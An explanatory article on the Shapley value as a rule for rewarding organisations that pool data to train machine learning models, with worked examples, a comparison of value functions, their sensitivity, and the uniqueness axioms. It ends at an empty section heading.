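# The Shapley value as a reward rule for data contributors in collaborative machine learning

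## Data sharing as a cooperative game

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the gains of a joint undertaking among its participants. It comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups can achieve together and how they might share the gains. It gives each member the average of what that member adds to the group, taken over all the orders in which the members could have joined. Since 2019, machine learning researchers have applied the rule to training data. One application is deciding what each organisation should get in return when several pool their data to train a better model than any of them could build alone.

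Such organisations usually have too little data, or data that is too narrow. A hospital with few patients sees few cases of a disease, perhaps mostly in one age group. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of such a hospital using others' records to predict how diabetes progresses. They also mention farmers who combine sensor readings to model how weather and pests affect their crops, and property agencies that pool their sales data to predict prices. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* that, in online advertising, different retailers may each know part of what the same people browse and buy.

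Collecting data costs money, and a firm that shares its data can lose its lead over competitors. Few organisations will therefore share without knowing what they will get in return. In the Newsweek opinion piece *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, Klosowski (2026) argues that agreements between hospitals and universities should specify this, and lists computing time, access to the finished model and a share of the research funding as possible returns. This leaves open how much each contributor should receive. If three hospitals contribute and one of them provided most of the useful records, that hospital will consider an equal split unfair and may decline to take part.

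The usual setup includes a mediator, a trusted body that receives the data, measures its value, trains the model and distributes the rewards. A government agency or a data-sharing platform could fill this role. Sim and colleagues (2020) assume that the parties are honest about their data. This assumption matters a good deal when rewards depend on what each party submits.

### Coalitions and their values

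Each contributor of data is called a party. A coalition is any subset of the parties, including a single party or none, and the grand coalition is all of them. The value function, v, gives each coalition a number for how good a model its pooled data would produce. This number could be the model's accuracy on test cases, or the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. A coalition with no members has no data and a value of zero. The parties and the value function define the game. The parties make no moves in it, and the problem is to decide how to reward them given the value of every coalition.

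Take an invented example with three parties, A, B and C, which one can picture as hospitals.

| Coalition | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 6 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

A mediator could obtain these figures by training seven models, one on each combination of datasets, and scoring them. (With ten parties it would need 1,023 models, which is why the cost of computation has a literature of its own.)

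A party's marginal contribution to a coalition is the rise in v when the party joins. It depends heavily on which parties are already in the coalition. B's data adds 5 on its own, raising v from 0 to 5. It adds only 1 to A's data, raising v from 6 to 7, but adds 5 to C's data, raising v from 3 to 8.

Two properties of value functions come up constantly. A value function is monotone if more data never lowers the value: whenever coalition S lies inside a larger coalition T, v(S) ≤ v(T). It is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that a party adds no more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. In symbols, for a party i outside T,

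v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

The example has both properties, but real data may have neither. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) treated 22 British health centres that had supplied patients to the UK Biobank, a large medical database, as separate contributors to a model for predicting cancer. For colon cancer, the centre in Nottingham had a clearly negative value. On average, adding its patients made the predictions worse, which cannot happen under a monotone value function. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that the cause is an unusual patient group. In the whole population, older people are more likely to be diagnosed, and age is the strongest single predictor, but the healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly in age.

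The assumption of diminishing returns can also fail. If one hospital holds the scans and another holds the diagnoses for the same patients, neither can train a diagnostic model alone, but together they can, so each dataset is worth more when combined with the other. But overlap is the more common problem when parties collect the same kind of data, and it makes the example above hard to settle.

### Two simple rules that mislead

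The most obvious rule pays each party what its data is worth alone, which is 6 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C. These amounts add up to 14, but the pooled data is worth only 10, so a mediator with 10 units to hand out would have to scale the payments down to about 4.3, 3.6 and 2.1.

Scaling stand-alone payments does not stop them from rewarding duplicated information. The datasets of A and B are worth 6 and 5 separately but only 7 together, so adding their separate values counts 4 units of shared information twice. C's data duplicates nothing the others have and adds 3 to any coalition it joins. Stand-alone pay still gives B much more than C, even though A also supplies much of the information B is paid for.

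One could instead pay each party the amount the group would lose if it left. Without A the others reach 8, so A's departure lowers the total by 2. B's departure lowers it by 1 and C's by 3, so C now ranks first and B last. These payments add up to 6. The remaining 4 units are the overlap between A and B, and neither is paid for it because the other still supplies the shared information after one leaves. If two parties held identical data and there were no third party, each would receive nothing, even though the model depends entirely on that data. Scaling the payments up to a total of 10 creates a different problem, because C would get 5 although it never adds more than 3 to any group.

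In machine learning this second rule is called leave-one-out, and Ghorbani and Zou compared it with the Shapley value on single training examples. They took three datasets with some wrong labels and inspected the examples from least to most valuable, to see how quickly each method found the errors. The Shapley value needed the fewest inspections. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, but about as badly as random inspection with the two other models.

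Sim and colleagues (2020) objected more generally to both rules. If a party's data becomes more useful to some coalition and less useful to none, its reward should rise, but under these rules it may not. If A's and B's data overlapped less, so that together they were worth 9 instead of 7, and every other figure stayed the same, B would add 3 to A's data instead of 1. But B's data alone would still be worth 5, and removing it from the full group would still lower the group's value by 1, so neither rule would increase B's reward.

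### The Shapley value

The two rules have something in common. Stand-alone value is what a party adds when it joins first, and the loss on leaving is what it adds when it joins last. Each takes one position in the queue and disregards the rest. The Shapley value, written φ (phi), averages over all of them:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ ( v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ).

Here n is the number of parties, the sum runs over all n! orders in which they could join, and P is the set of parties that come before i in a given order. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) imagine someone collecting the datasets in random order, with each owner receiving the value its data adds to the data already collected. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it would receive.

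Three parties can join in six orders. In the order A, B, C, party A raises the value from 0 to 6, B raises it from 6 to 7, and C raises it from 7 to 10. The other five orders work the same way.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 5 | 3 |
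| Sum | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Shapley value (sum ÷ 6) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Every row adds up to 10 because, in any order, the total starts at zero and ends at the value of the grand coalition. The averages therefore also add up to 10 without scaling.

B and C receive equal rewards, although B's data is worth 5 alone and C's only 3. As the table shows, whichever of A and B comes first gets credit for the information they share, and the other gets credit only for the rest of its data. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so the rule splits the 4 units of overlap equally, leaving A with 6 − 2 = 4 and B with 5 − 2 = 3. C's data has no overlap, so C keeps its 3. In the variant where A and B overlap less and are worth 9 together, the same calculation raises B's share from 3 to 3⅓, whereas the rewards under the two simple rules did not change.

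The orders are used only for averaging. If a mediator rewarded contributors by their actual date of joining, B would receive either 1 or 5 for the same records, depending on whether B joined before or after A, and each would have reason to join before the other. Treating all orders as equally likely makes the reward independent of when each contributor actually joined.

A second form of the formula does away with orders and sums over coalitions:

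φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The sum now runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of parties in S. The two forms agree because the second groups together all the orders that place the same parties ahead of i. The parties in S can arrive before i in |S|! ways, and the remaining parties can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parties in S come before i.

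Tamine and colleagues rewrite this form to make it easier to calculate by hand. They average the party's marginal contributions within each coalition size, then average across the sizes. A adds 6 to the empty coalition. To coalitions of one it adds 2 (joining B) or 6 (joining C), which averages 4. To the coalition of B and C it adds 2. The mean of 6, 4 and 2 is 4, as before. For B the three figures are 5, 3 and 1, with a mean of 3, and for C they are all 3. Because all sizes count equally, a party that adds a lot to small coalitions gets credit for it even if it adds little when it joins all the others.

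The same pattern appears with measured values. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression model to synthetic data from three sources and scored each coalition by how much its data improved the model's predictions on a held-out set. The first source had 400 data points, the second had 300 that nobody else held, and the third had 250 that the first source also held. Alone, the third source scored slightly higher than the second, 0.1346 against 0.1306. The ranking reversed when each was combined with the first source, with the second raising the score to 0.1647 and the third only to 0.1469. The Shapley values were 0.049 for the second source and 0.042 for the third. The gap is small, but rewards based on stand-alone scores would have favoured the third source, even though its data was redundant.

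### From market games to trained models

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 in "A Value for n-Person Games". He proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, and much of its later appeal rests on that proof. Early applications were in economics. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) used it to work out how a landlord and landless peasants would divide a harvest, and how much traders who each own one glove would receive. In the glove market, a left and a right glove together sell for a dollar, and an odd glove sells for nothing. If two traders own right gloves and one owns a left, the left glove's owner gets two thirds of the dollar and the others get a sixth each. Paying each trader the amount by which the total would fall if they left would give the whole dollar to the left glove's owner, since either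 of the other two could leave without reducing the total. The Shapley value gives the right gloves' owners something because a pair still needs one of them.

Shapley stated two assumptions behind the calculation. A single number must describe what a coalition can secure whatever outsiders do, and the players must measure their gains on a common scale and be able to transfer them freely to one another, as they can with money. Both assumptions need checking when the asset is data. The accuracy of a model trained by two hospitals does not depend on what a third hospital does, but the profit that two retailers make from a model may well depend on whether a third retailer has a better one.

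Economists and computer scientists had used the Shapley value to price personal data before 2019, but they calculated what the data was worth with simple formulas borrowed from network games and recommendation systems. Two papers that year replaced these formulas with trained models. Jia and colleagues were building a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the United States, in which patients would submit parts of their medical records and analysts would pay to train models on them. They needed a way to divide the payments among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou considered a similar problem, in which the medical histories of a thousand patients train a model to recognise heart disease, and called their solution "data Shapley". They stressed that the value it assigns to data depends on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the other contributors, so it is not a price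 for the data alone.

In both papers, the parties divide a sum, typically money. In 2020, Sim and colleagues proposed using the model itself as the reward. They argued that a hospital joining a diabetes project mostly wants better predictions, and that there may be no revenue to share. In their scheme, each party receives its own trained model, whose quality depends on the party's contribution. This breaks Shapley's second assumption, because many parties can have the same model at almost no extra cost, and the rewards together can be worth far more than v of the grand coalition. Proportional shares are then harder to justify, and Sim and colleagues adapt them with an adjustable exponent in a rule known as rho-Shapley.

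Later work changes parts of this framework. In *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) keep the reward scheme but measure a party's contribution by the factor by which it improves a coalition's model, rather than by the difference, as in the original. Sim and colleagues (2026) do not assume that parties are honest, and look for a value function under which a party can expect to do best by submitting its true data.

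### Single data points and whole datasets

The formula applies whatever the players are, and researchers have used it in two different ways. In the first, each player is a single training example, such as an image, a sentence or one patient's record. In the second, each player is the owner of a whole dataset. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) defines these as separate games and discusses the second under federated learning, a way of training in which owners keep their data and share only model updates. Tamine and colleagues treat the first as a special case of the second, in which every owner contributes one data point.

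The same mathematics applies to valuing single examples and valuing contributors, but the purposes differ. Values for single examples help an engineer find wrong labels, discard harmful data or decide what to collect next. A reward rule for hospitals has to give them reasons to join and stay, because a hospital can refuse to take part, join a rival group or hold back its best records. Valuing each patient's data separately also involves far more coalitions. A thousand patients form 2 to the power of 1,000 coalitions, a number with 302 digits, while three hospitals form eight. Sim and colleagues (2026) focus on obtaining large datasets from a few sources, such as companies and hospitals, and set aside the work on individual data points, where scale may be the greater challenge.

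Adding up the shares of a hospital's patients does not generally give the hospital's share. Suppose three patients' records all teach a model the same thing, so any one of them is enough to reach a value of 1. Two of the patients belong to one hospital and the third to another. If the records are the players, each gets a third, so the first hospital's records total two thirds. That hospital gets only a half if the hospitals are the players, because either hospital's data would be enough alone. The second calculation is the relevant one for rewarding the parties to a joint project, because the players are the parties and each contributes its dataset as a whole.

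## Choosing a measure of what pooled data is worth

In the running example, the value of every coalition was given. In a real project, the mediator must choose how to measure it. Different methods can rank the same datasets differently, and the Shapley formula does not correct a poor choice.

### Accuracy on a validation set

The simplest method uses a validation set, which consists of records that nobody trains on. A coalition's value is its model's accuracy on these records minus the accuracy of guessing without data, for instance by always predicting the most common outcome.

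Leaving out the subtraction changes the shares. Suppose guessing is right 50 per cent of the time and the model trained on everyone's data is right 90 per cent of the time. The data has added 40 points of accuracy, which the parties should divide. If the mediator gives the empty coalition a value of zero but credits every other coalition with its full accuracy, the parties divide 90 points instead. Whoever joins first gets credit for the 50 points that guessing would have achieved. Each party comes first equally often, so the formula splits those 50 points equally, which brings the percentage shares closer together regardless of the quality of the data.

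Accuracy measures what the parties usually want, but they must first agree on a validation set. Sim and colleagues (2020) describe two private hospitals that pool their data to predict diabetes. One wants accurate predictions for women, the other for young patients. The mediator has to decide how many of each to include in the validation set, and the hospitals' future patients may not resemble either group.

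Suppose that on patients like the first hospital's, the first hospital's data alone improves accuracy by 20 points, the second's by 8, and both together by 24. On patients like the second hospital's, the two individual gains are reversed and the joint gain is still 24. If the validation set contains only the first kind of patient, the first hospital's Shapley value is 18, the average of 20 and 24 − 8, and the second's is 6. With only the second kind, these values are reversed. On a mixed set, accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on the two kinds of patient, and the Shapley values are averaged in the same way. The first hospital's share rises steadily from 25 to 75 per cent as the proportion of patients like its own rises from none to all. Each hospital has a good argument for a validation set that resembles its own patients, since it will use the model on them.

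Sim and colleagues (2020) found the same sensitivity in an experiment. They divided 800 training records among several parties in five different ways and valued each division on ten validation sets of 200 records. They drew some sets at random and concentrated others on part of the range of one input. They scored models by the probability given to the true outcomes, not by accuracy. The Shapley values varied widely from one validation set to the next, and parties whose data differed most from the validation set received much lower values. Even so, they would prefer accuracy to their own alternative in the unlikely event that all parties could agree on a validation set.

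### Information gain

Their alternative does without a validation set. It relies on a Bayesian model, which starts from a probability distribution over the possible values of its parameters, called the prior, and narrows that distribution as data comes in. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out the distribution is. The value of a coalition's data D is the fall in entropy of the parameters θ (theta):

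v(C) = H(θ) − H(θ | D).

In a simple case, each hospital repeatedly measures the same unknown quantity. If one measurement is as uncertain as the prior, n independent measurements give an information gain of ½ log₂(1 + n) bits. A hundred measurements give 3.33 bits and two hundred give 3.83. If two hospitals each contribute a hundred measurements, the second hospital's data adds only about half a bit to the first's, although it would give 3.33 bits alone.

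Information gain is monotone because more data cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the parameters. In some models, an unusual batch of records can still increase it. In linear regression with a known noise level, the remaining uncertainty depends only on the inputs, so information gain is monotone for every dataset.

Diminishing returns require a further assumption, that the parties' datasets are independent of each other given θ. In other words, someone who already knew the true parameters would learn nothing about one hospital's records from another's. The proof rewrites party i's marginal contribution to a coalition C as

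H(Dᵢ | D) − H(Dᵢ | θ, D),

where D is again the coalition's data. The first term is how unpredictable i's data is to someone who has seen the coalition's data, and it can only fall as the coalition grows. The second is how unpredictable it is to someone who also knows θ. Under the assumption, the coalition's data makes no difference to this second term, which is therefore the same for every coalition. The marginal contribution must then shrink, or at least not grow, as the coalition gets larger.

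The assumption can easily fail. Suppose one hospital's blood-pressure monitor has an unknown error, and another party has only calibration tests of that monitor. The tests alone give no information about blood pressure, but they make the hospital's readings much more useful, so they add more when the readings are already in the pool.

A larger information gain does not guarantee better predictions. Sim and colleagues (2020) identify three situations in which the link is weak: the model does not suit the data, the prior is already close to the truth, or each party has enough data to train a good model alone. On a diabetes dataset, the model a party received predicted better than one trained on its own data in 631 of 750 cases when the type of model suited the data, and in 388 when it did not.

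Information gain can also miss errors in the outcomes. Sim and colleagues (2026) point out that their group's earlier formula for regression uses only the inputs, so data from a hospital would lose no value if the hospital recorded patients' ages and test results correctly but mixed up their diagnoses. The formula also treats a copied record as a new measurement, so submitting data twice raises its value.

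### Volume and log-likelihood

A related method measures the diversity of the inputs directly. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark for data valuation methods, gives the definition. If each record is a list of numbers x, such as age, weight and blood pressure, the volume of a dataset is

v = √ det( Σ x xᵀ ),

where the sum runs over all records and det is the determinant of the resulting matrix. The volume is large when records point in many different directions. It is zero if, say, weight is the same multiple of age in every record, however many records there are. It is also zero if a dataset has fewer records than measurements per record, so two small datasets can each be worth nothing and have a positive value together.

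Volume requires no validation set or training, but like information gain, it ignores labels. *OpenDataVal* warns that such a measure cannot judge label quality, and notes that earlier work found this to be a frequent cause of poor results. Repeating records also increases volume. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes a volume-based method designed to resist this, on the reasoning that copies add no diversity. Tamine and colleagues (2026) caution that such methods generally define a different kind of value, rather than a less computationally demanding estimate of a Shapley value based on model performance.

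For Bayesian linear regression with plenty of data and independent, equally uncertain priors on the coefficients, information gain is roughly the logarithm of the volume plus a constant. The two measures therefore almost always rank two coalitions' data in the same order, but the Shapley value can still divide the reward differently depending on which measure is used.

The remaining candidate returns to a validation set but scores probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. Sim and colleagues (2026) define a coalition's value as

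v(C) = log p(T | D) − log p(T),

where T is the validation set and p(T | D) is the probability that the model gives to it after training on the coalition's data. This score distinguishes models that accuracy treats as equal. Suppose one model gives a patient a 95 per cent chance of having heart disease and another gives 51 per cent. Both predict the disease, so they get the same mark for accuracy. If the patient has it, their log-likelihoods are −0.05 and −0.67. If not, they are −3.00 and −0.71, a heavy penalty for the confident mistake.

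This value can be negative, and it is monotone only in expectation, because an unlucky batch of records can make the validation set less probable under the model. The parties must also agree on a Bayesian model and on how the validation data relates to its parameters. When Sim and colleagues (2026) added enough noise to the validation outcomes, a party's true data sometimes scored lower than half of that data or a deliberately corrupted version of it. Training on less or worse data left the model less certain, which matched the noisy outcomes better. However, if the validation set is sound and the parties have not seen it, the score gives them a reason to be honest.

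If no validation set is available, the mediator can hold back part of each party's data and measure every coalition's value on each held-back part. To prevent a party from matching its training data to its own test, Sim and colleagues (2026) leave that party's part out when they add up its reward. This could settle the two hospitals' dispute, with the odd result that each would earn a reward only for improving predictions about the other's patients. Leaving out a party's own part also weakens fairness, because two parties that contribute equally can get different rewards when the mediator judges them on slightly different records.

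### How far the choice moves the rewards

Parties can agree on which coalitions have better data and still disagree about the shares. In the running example, suppose one mediator uses the original values, another squares them and a third takes their square roots. All three rank the seven coalitions in the same order.

| Measure | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 40% | 30% | 30% |
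| v squared | 40% | 26% | 34% |
| Square root of v | 38% | 32% | 30% |

B and C are equal under the first measure, C is ahead under the second, and B is ahead under the third. This happens because the Shapley value averages differences in value, and changing the scale alters their relative size. Squaring enlarges differences between high values more than differences between low ones. C's step from 7 to 10, when it joins A and B, becomes 49 to 100, while B's step from 0 to 5 becomes 0 to 25. Squaring therefore favours parties that improve an already good model, while the square root favours parties whose data is useful alone. Only multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the shares unchanged.

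Stand-alone pay and leave-one-out each rank the parties in the same order under all three measures, because each compares them at a single point on the scale. The Shapley value combines contributions from different points, so it depends on how far apart those points are.

Data scientists make equivalent choices routinely, for instance when they report a model's error as a mean squared error or as its square root. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, investigated how much such choices matter. Semivalues are rules that, like the Shapley value, take a weighted average of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on coalition size. Diehl and Wilson argue that a learning task settles only which model to train on the full data. It does not settle how to score the hypothetical models trained on parts of it, and they varied three choices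 that it leaves open:

- **Small coalitions.** A method that works on a thousand records may be undefined on ten. An analyst can treat any coalition below some size as if it had no data, and they tried thresholds of up to a tenth of the dataset.
- **The scale of the score.** For regression, they compared mean squared error with its square root.
- **The cost of errors.** For classification, they subtracted a penalty for false alarms from the rate of correct detections, and raised the weight of the penalty from 1 to 1.5 in small steps.

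They applied these variations to three classification and two regression datasets, many of them medical or social, treating each record as a player. For each record they compared the most and least favourable settings, measuring rewards in units of the average payout. Most records in every dataset were sensitive to the settings. In the credit data, the choice of threshold for small coalitions changed the median record's reward by about 5 average payouts, and some records' rewards by as much as 15. Ranks shifted too, although every dataset had some records that hardly moved. If an analyst discarded the lowest tenth of records, the choice of measure would determine whether 2 to 5 per cent of them were discarded.

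The charge is that the analyst who computes these valuations can game them. An analyst who wants to favour one group of contributors can search for the measure that gives the group the highest value, and the search takes little computation beyond the original calculation. To test a new threshold for small coalitions, the analyst only has to replace those coalitions' scores and redo the sum. With the penalty for false alarms, the group's total value changes linearly with the penalty's weight, so the best weight for the group is always at one end of the permitted range. Diehl and Wilson also tested random groups containing a tenth of the records, and found that some members' gains did not simply cancel out others' losses. An outsider would find the favouritism hard to detect, because every measure in the search is defensible.

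In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) independently raised the same concern and developed a way to measure it. They trained logistic regression models on eight public datasets, using 100 training and 50 test records from each. They then ranked the training records by their value under different scores, including accuracy, F1 (which balances missed cases against false alarms) and log-likelihood. They kept the test records and the sampled orders of joining the same, so any difference between the rankings came from the score.

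The table gives the Kendall correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The table also includes the Banzhaf value, a semivalue that gives every coalition equal weight.

| Dataset | Accuracy and F1, Shapley | Accuracy and F1, Banzhaf | Accuracy and log-likelihood, Shapley | Accuracy and log-likelihood, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
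| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2Dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

A correlation of −0.47 means that accuracy and F1 rank nearly three quarters of all pairs of records in the credit data in opposite orders. The ten best records under one score included only about two of the ten best under the other. Banzhaf rankings changed much less between accuracy and F1, except on one dataset, but this advantage largely disappeared when the comparison was with log-likelihood.

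To summarise stability in one number, Tamine and colleagues (2025) use the fact that accuracy, F1 and similar scores are approximately weighted sums of the fraction of test cases that the model correctly labels positive and the fraction it labels positive, correctly or not. Each training record has a Shapley value for each of these two fractions, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. Each score corresponds to a direction on that plane, and the order of the points along that direction gives the ranking of the records. As the direction rotates, pairs of records eventually swap positions in the ranking.

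Their robustness measure is the average angle one can turn before a given number of pairs have swapped order, divided by the largest possible average, 45 degrees. With a limit of 500 swaps, about a tenth of all pairs, the Shapley value scored between 0.06 (Titanic) and 0.23 (Wind), and Banzhaf scored between 0.19 and 0.82. For the Shapley value on the Titanic data, an average turn of less than three degrees was enough to reach 500 swaps. The average covers every direction, including some that don't correspond to any sensible score. This may be why the Breast data reached only 0.22 although accuracy and F1 ranked its records almost identically.

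Some choices have smaller effects. When Tamine and colleagues (2025) mixed squared and absolute error in different proportions on three regression datasets, robustness was 0.99 on two and about 0.7 on the third. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network, but still scoring by accuracy, changed the rankings less than replacing the score did.

Both papers valued single records, so their figures do not transfer directly to a project with three hospitals. The treatment of small coalitions should matter much less there, because even the smallest non-empty coalition holds a hospital's entire dataset. Choosing a score and a validation set remains a problem however large the datasets are, as the running example and the two hospitals show.

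### Checks before the parties sign

The parties can prevent anyone from searching for a convenient measure by fixing the measure before anyone sees the results. The agreement should name the score, the learning algorithm and its settings, and the value assigned to having no data. It should also specify how the mediator will select the validation records, but not disclose the records, since a party that knows them can tailor its data to them. Diehl and Wilson doubt that openness is enough if the mediator remains free to choose the measure. They suggest keeping a traceable record of how the measure was chosen, requiring the participants' consent, or having regulators in each field limit the choices.

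The parties can also name two or three reasonable alternative measures and have the mediator calculate the shares under each, first in a trial on sample data and later on the full datasets. Testing a new score or validation set takes little extra computation because the mediator can apply it to models it has already trained, whereas a new learning algorithm requires training the models again.

The mediator should then report the range of each party's share and any changes in rank. In the running example, A receives 38 to 40 per cent and always comes first. B receives 26 to 32 per cent and C 30 to 34, and their order depends on the measure. With a million pounds at stake, B's reward would vary by about £60,000. The parties might accept that, or agree beforehand to pay B and C equally if the measures rank them differently.

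## Choosing the division rule: the Shapley value and its alternatives

Once the parties have agreed on a value function, the mediator needs a rule that turns the values of coalitions into a reward for each party. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) points out that researchers who choose the Shapley value for data almost always give the reason that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Tamine and colleagues (2026) still give this reason. It is indeed the only such rule, but that justifies choosing it only if all four axioms suit the project, and one of them often does not.

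### The four axioms

Write φᵢ(v) for the reward of party i when the value function is v, and N for the grand coalition.

Efficiency means that the rewards add up to the value of all the data: Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N). If pooling the data adds 40 points of accuracy, the parties' shares add up to 40 points.

Symmetry requires that two parties, i and j, receive equal rewards if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. Formally, if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for all such coalitions S, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). Because only the effect on the model counts, a hospital that spent ten years collecting its records gets no more than one that obtained equally useful records for free.

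The null-party axiom gives zero reward to a party that never changes the value of any coalition, however many records it submitted. Formally, if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0. Many papers use a slightly stronger version, in which a party that adds the same amount c to every coalition receives c. In the running example, C always adds 3, so it receives 3.

Linearity requires that φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) and that multiplying v by a constant multiplies the rewards by the same constant. For example, if a model's score is its score on women plus its score on men, each party's reward is the sum of its rewards for the two scores taken separately.

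Shapley's original list, reproduced in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, has only three axioms because one of them covers both efficiency and null parties.

### Why only one rule satisfies them

The proof splits v into terms, one for each coalition. A coalition's term, c(R), is the part of its value that the smaller coalitions inside it do not account for:

c(R) = v(R) − Σ c(T),

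where the sum runs over all non-empty coalitions T that are inside R and smaller than it. In the running example, the terms for the single parties are 6, 5 and 3. The term for A and B is 7 − 6 − 5 = −4, which is their overlap. A and C are worth 9, exactly the sum of their separate values, so their term is zero, and so is the term for B and C. The term for all three is 10 − (6 + 5 + 3 − 4) = 0.

Each term is a small game of its own, in which a coalition is worth c(R) if it contains everyone in R and nothing otherwise. Parties outside R are null and get zero. Parties inside R are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal rewards, and efficiency makes those rewards add up to c(R). Each therefore gets c(R) divided by the number of parties in R. Linearity then adds up the terms:

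φᵢ(v) = Σ c(R) / |R|, over all coalitions R that include i.

A receives 6 − 4/2 = 4, B receives 5 − 4/2 = 3, and C receives 3. The axioms determine the result at each step, so at most one rule can satisfy them all. The average over all orders of joining satisfies them, so it is that rule.

Shapley proved this in 1953 for superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose value by merging. Overlapping data breaks that condition, since A and B are worth a total of 11 separately but only 7 together. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* later proved the result for all games, so it still applies to overlapping data.

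Linearity is the least intuitive of the four axioms. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982; journal version 1985) showed that a simpler condition, strong monotonicity, can replace both linearity and the null-party axiom. It requires that if party i adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another game with the same parties, its reward in the first game must be at least as high as in the second. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry.

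The proof uses the case in which a party's contributions are the same in both games. The condition then applies in both directions, so the party's reward must also be the same. The mediator can therefore delete any term that does not involve the party. To find A's reward, the mediator deletes the terms for B alone and C alone, which leaves 6 for A and −4 for the overlap, a total of 2. In this smaller game, C adds nothing to any coalition and gets nothing. B appears only in the overlap, so its reward is the same as in a game consisting of the overlap alone, where A and B are interchangeable and get −2 each. Since B gets −2 and the rewards add up to 2, A gets 4, as before.

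### What happens without efficiency

Efficiency is hard to dispute when there is a fixed sum to divide. If a funder pays 10 units for the pooled data, the mediator cannot hand out 12, and handing out 6 leaves 4 undistributed. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, called efficiency a natural requirement for fair division, but they were studying how to measure the value of occupying a given role in a game, where the numbers don't have to add up to a particular total.

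Rewards in the form of trained models have no fixed total either. If A, B and C each get a copy of the model trained on everyone's data, and each copy is worth 10, the rewards total 30. Efficiency would limit the total to 10, and A would get a model worth 4 even though it could train one worth 6 alone. Reward rules for models therefore use a different set of fairness conditions.

Without efficiency, the other axioms no longer single out one rule. Dubey and colleagues proved that the remaining rules are the semivalues, provided that no party gets a negative reward when v is monotone and that a party adding a constant amount receives that amount. For a given set of parties, a semivalue has the form

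φᵢ(v) = Σ p(|S|) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without i. The weight p(s) applies to each coalition of size s. Any weights will do, as long as none is negative and the weights of all the coalitions that i could join add up to 1.

Dubey and colleagues showed that if the rewards must also stay the same when parties with useless data join the project, every semivalue corresponds to a kind of lottery. The lottery draws a number t between 0 and 1, and each of the other parties joins independently with probability t. Party i's semivalue is the average amount it then adds. Drawing t uniformly gives the Shapley value, and fixing it at a half gives the Banzhaf value. Fixing t at 1 gives leave-one-out, since everyone else is always present, and fixing it at 0 gives stand-alone pay.

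Ghorbani and Zou overlooked these other rules. They left efficiency off their list of conditions and stated that symmetry, additivity and the null-party axiom still lead to the Shapley value, up to a constant multiple. Leave-one-out is a counterexample because it satisfies all three conditions, but in the running example it pays 2, 1 and 3, which is not a multiple of the Shapley payments of 4, 3 and 3.

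Young's theorem also needs efficiency, because every semivalue is symmetric and strongly monotone. Sim and colleagues (2026) do not include efficiency among their fairness conditions for data rewards. They require monotonicity, zero reward for useless data and equal rewards for equal contributions, and every semivalue satisfies all three. They also require a party's reward to rise if its data becomes more useful to some coalition and less useful to none, the condition that the stand-alone and leave-one-out rules failed earlier. Every semivalue that gives some weight to each coalition size meets this condition, so the Shapley value is only one of infinitely many rules that are fair by these criteria.

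Kwon and Zou (2021) argue in *Beta Shapley* that efficiency is not essential in machine learning, because doubling every reward breaks the axiom but leaves the ranking of the data unchanged. This argument justifies a different total, but it doesn't by itself justify different weights. If a rule's rewards always add up to twice v(N) and it satisfies the other three axioms, the same proof shows that it is twice the Shapley value. Kwon and Zou give a separate reason for using different weights, based on noise in the scores.

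### Whether to keep linearity

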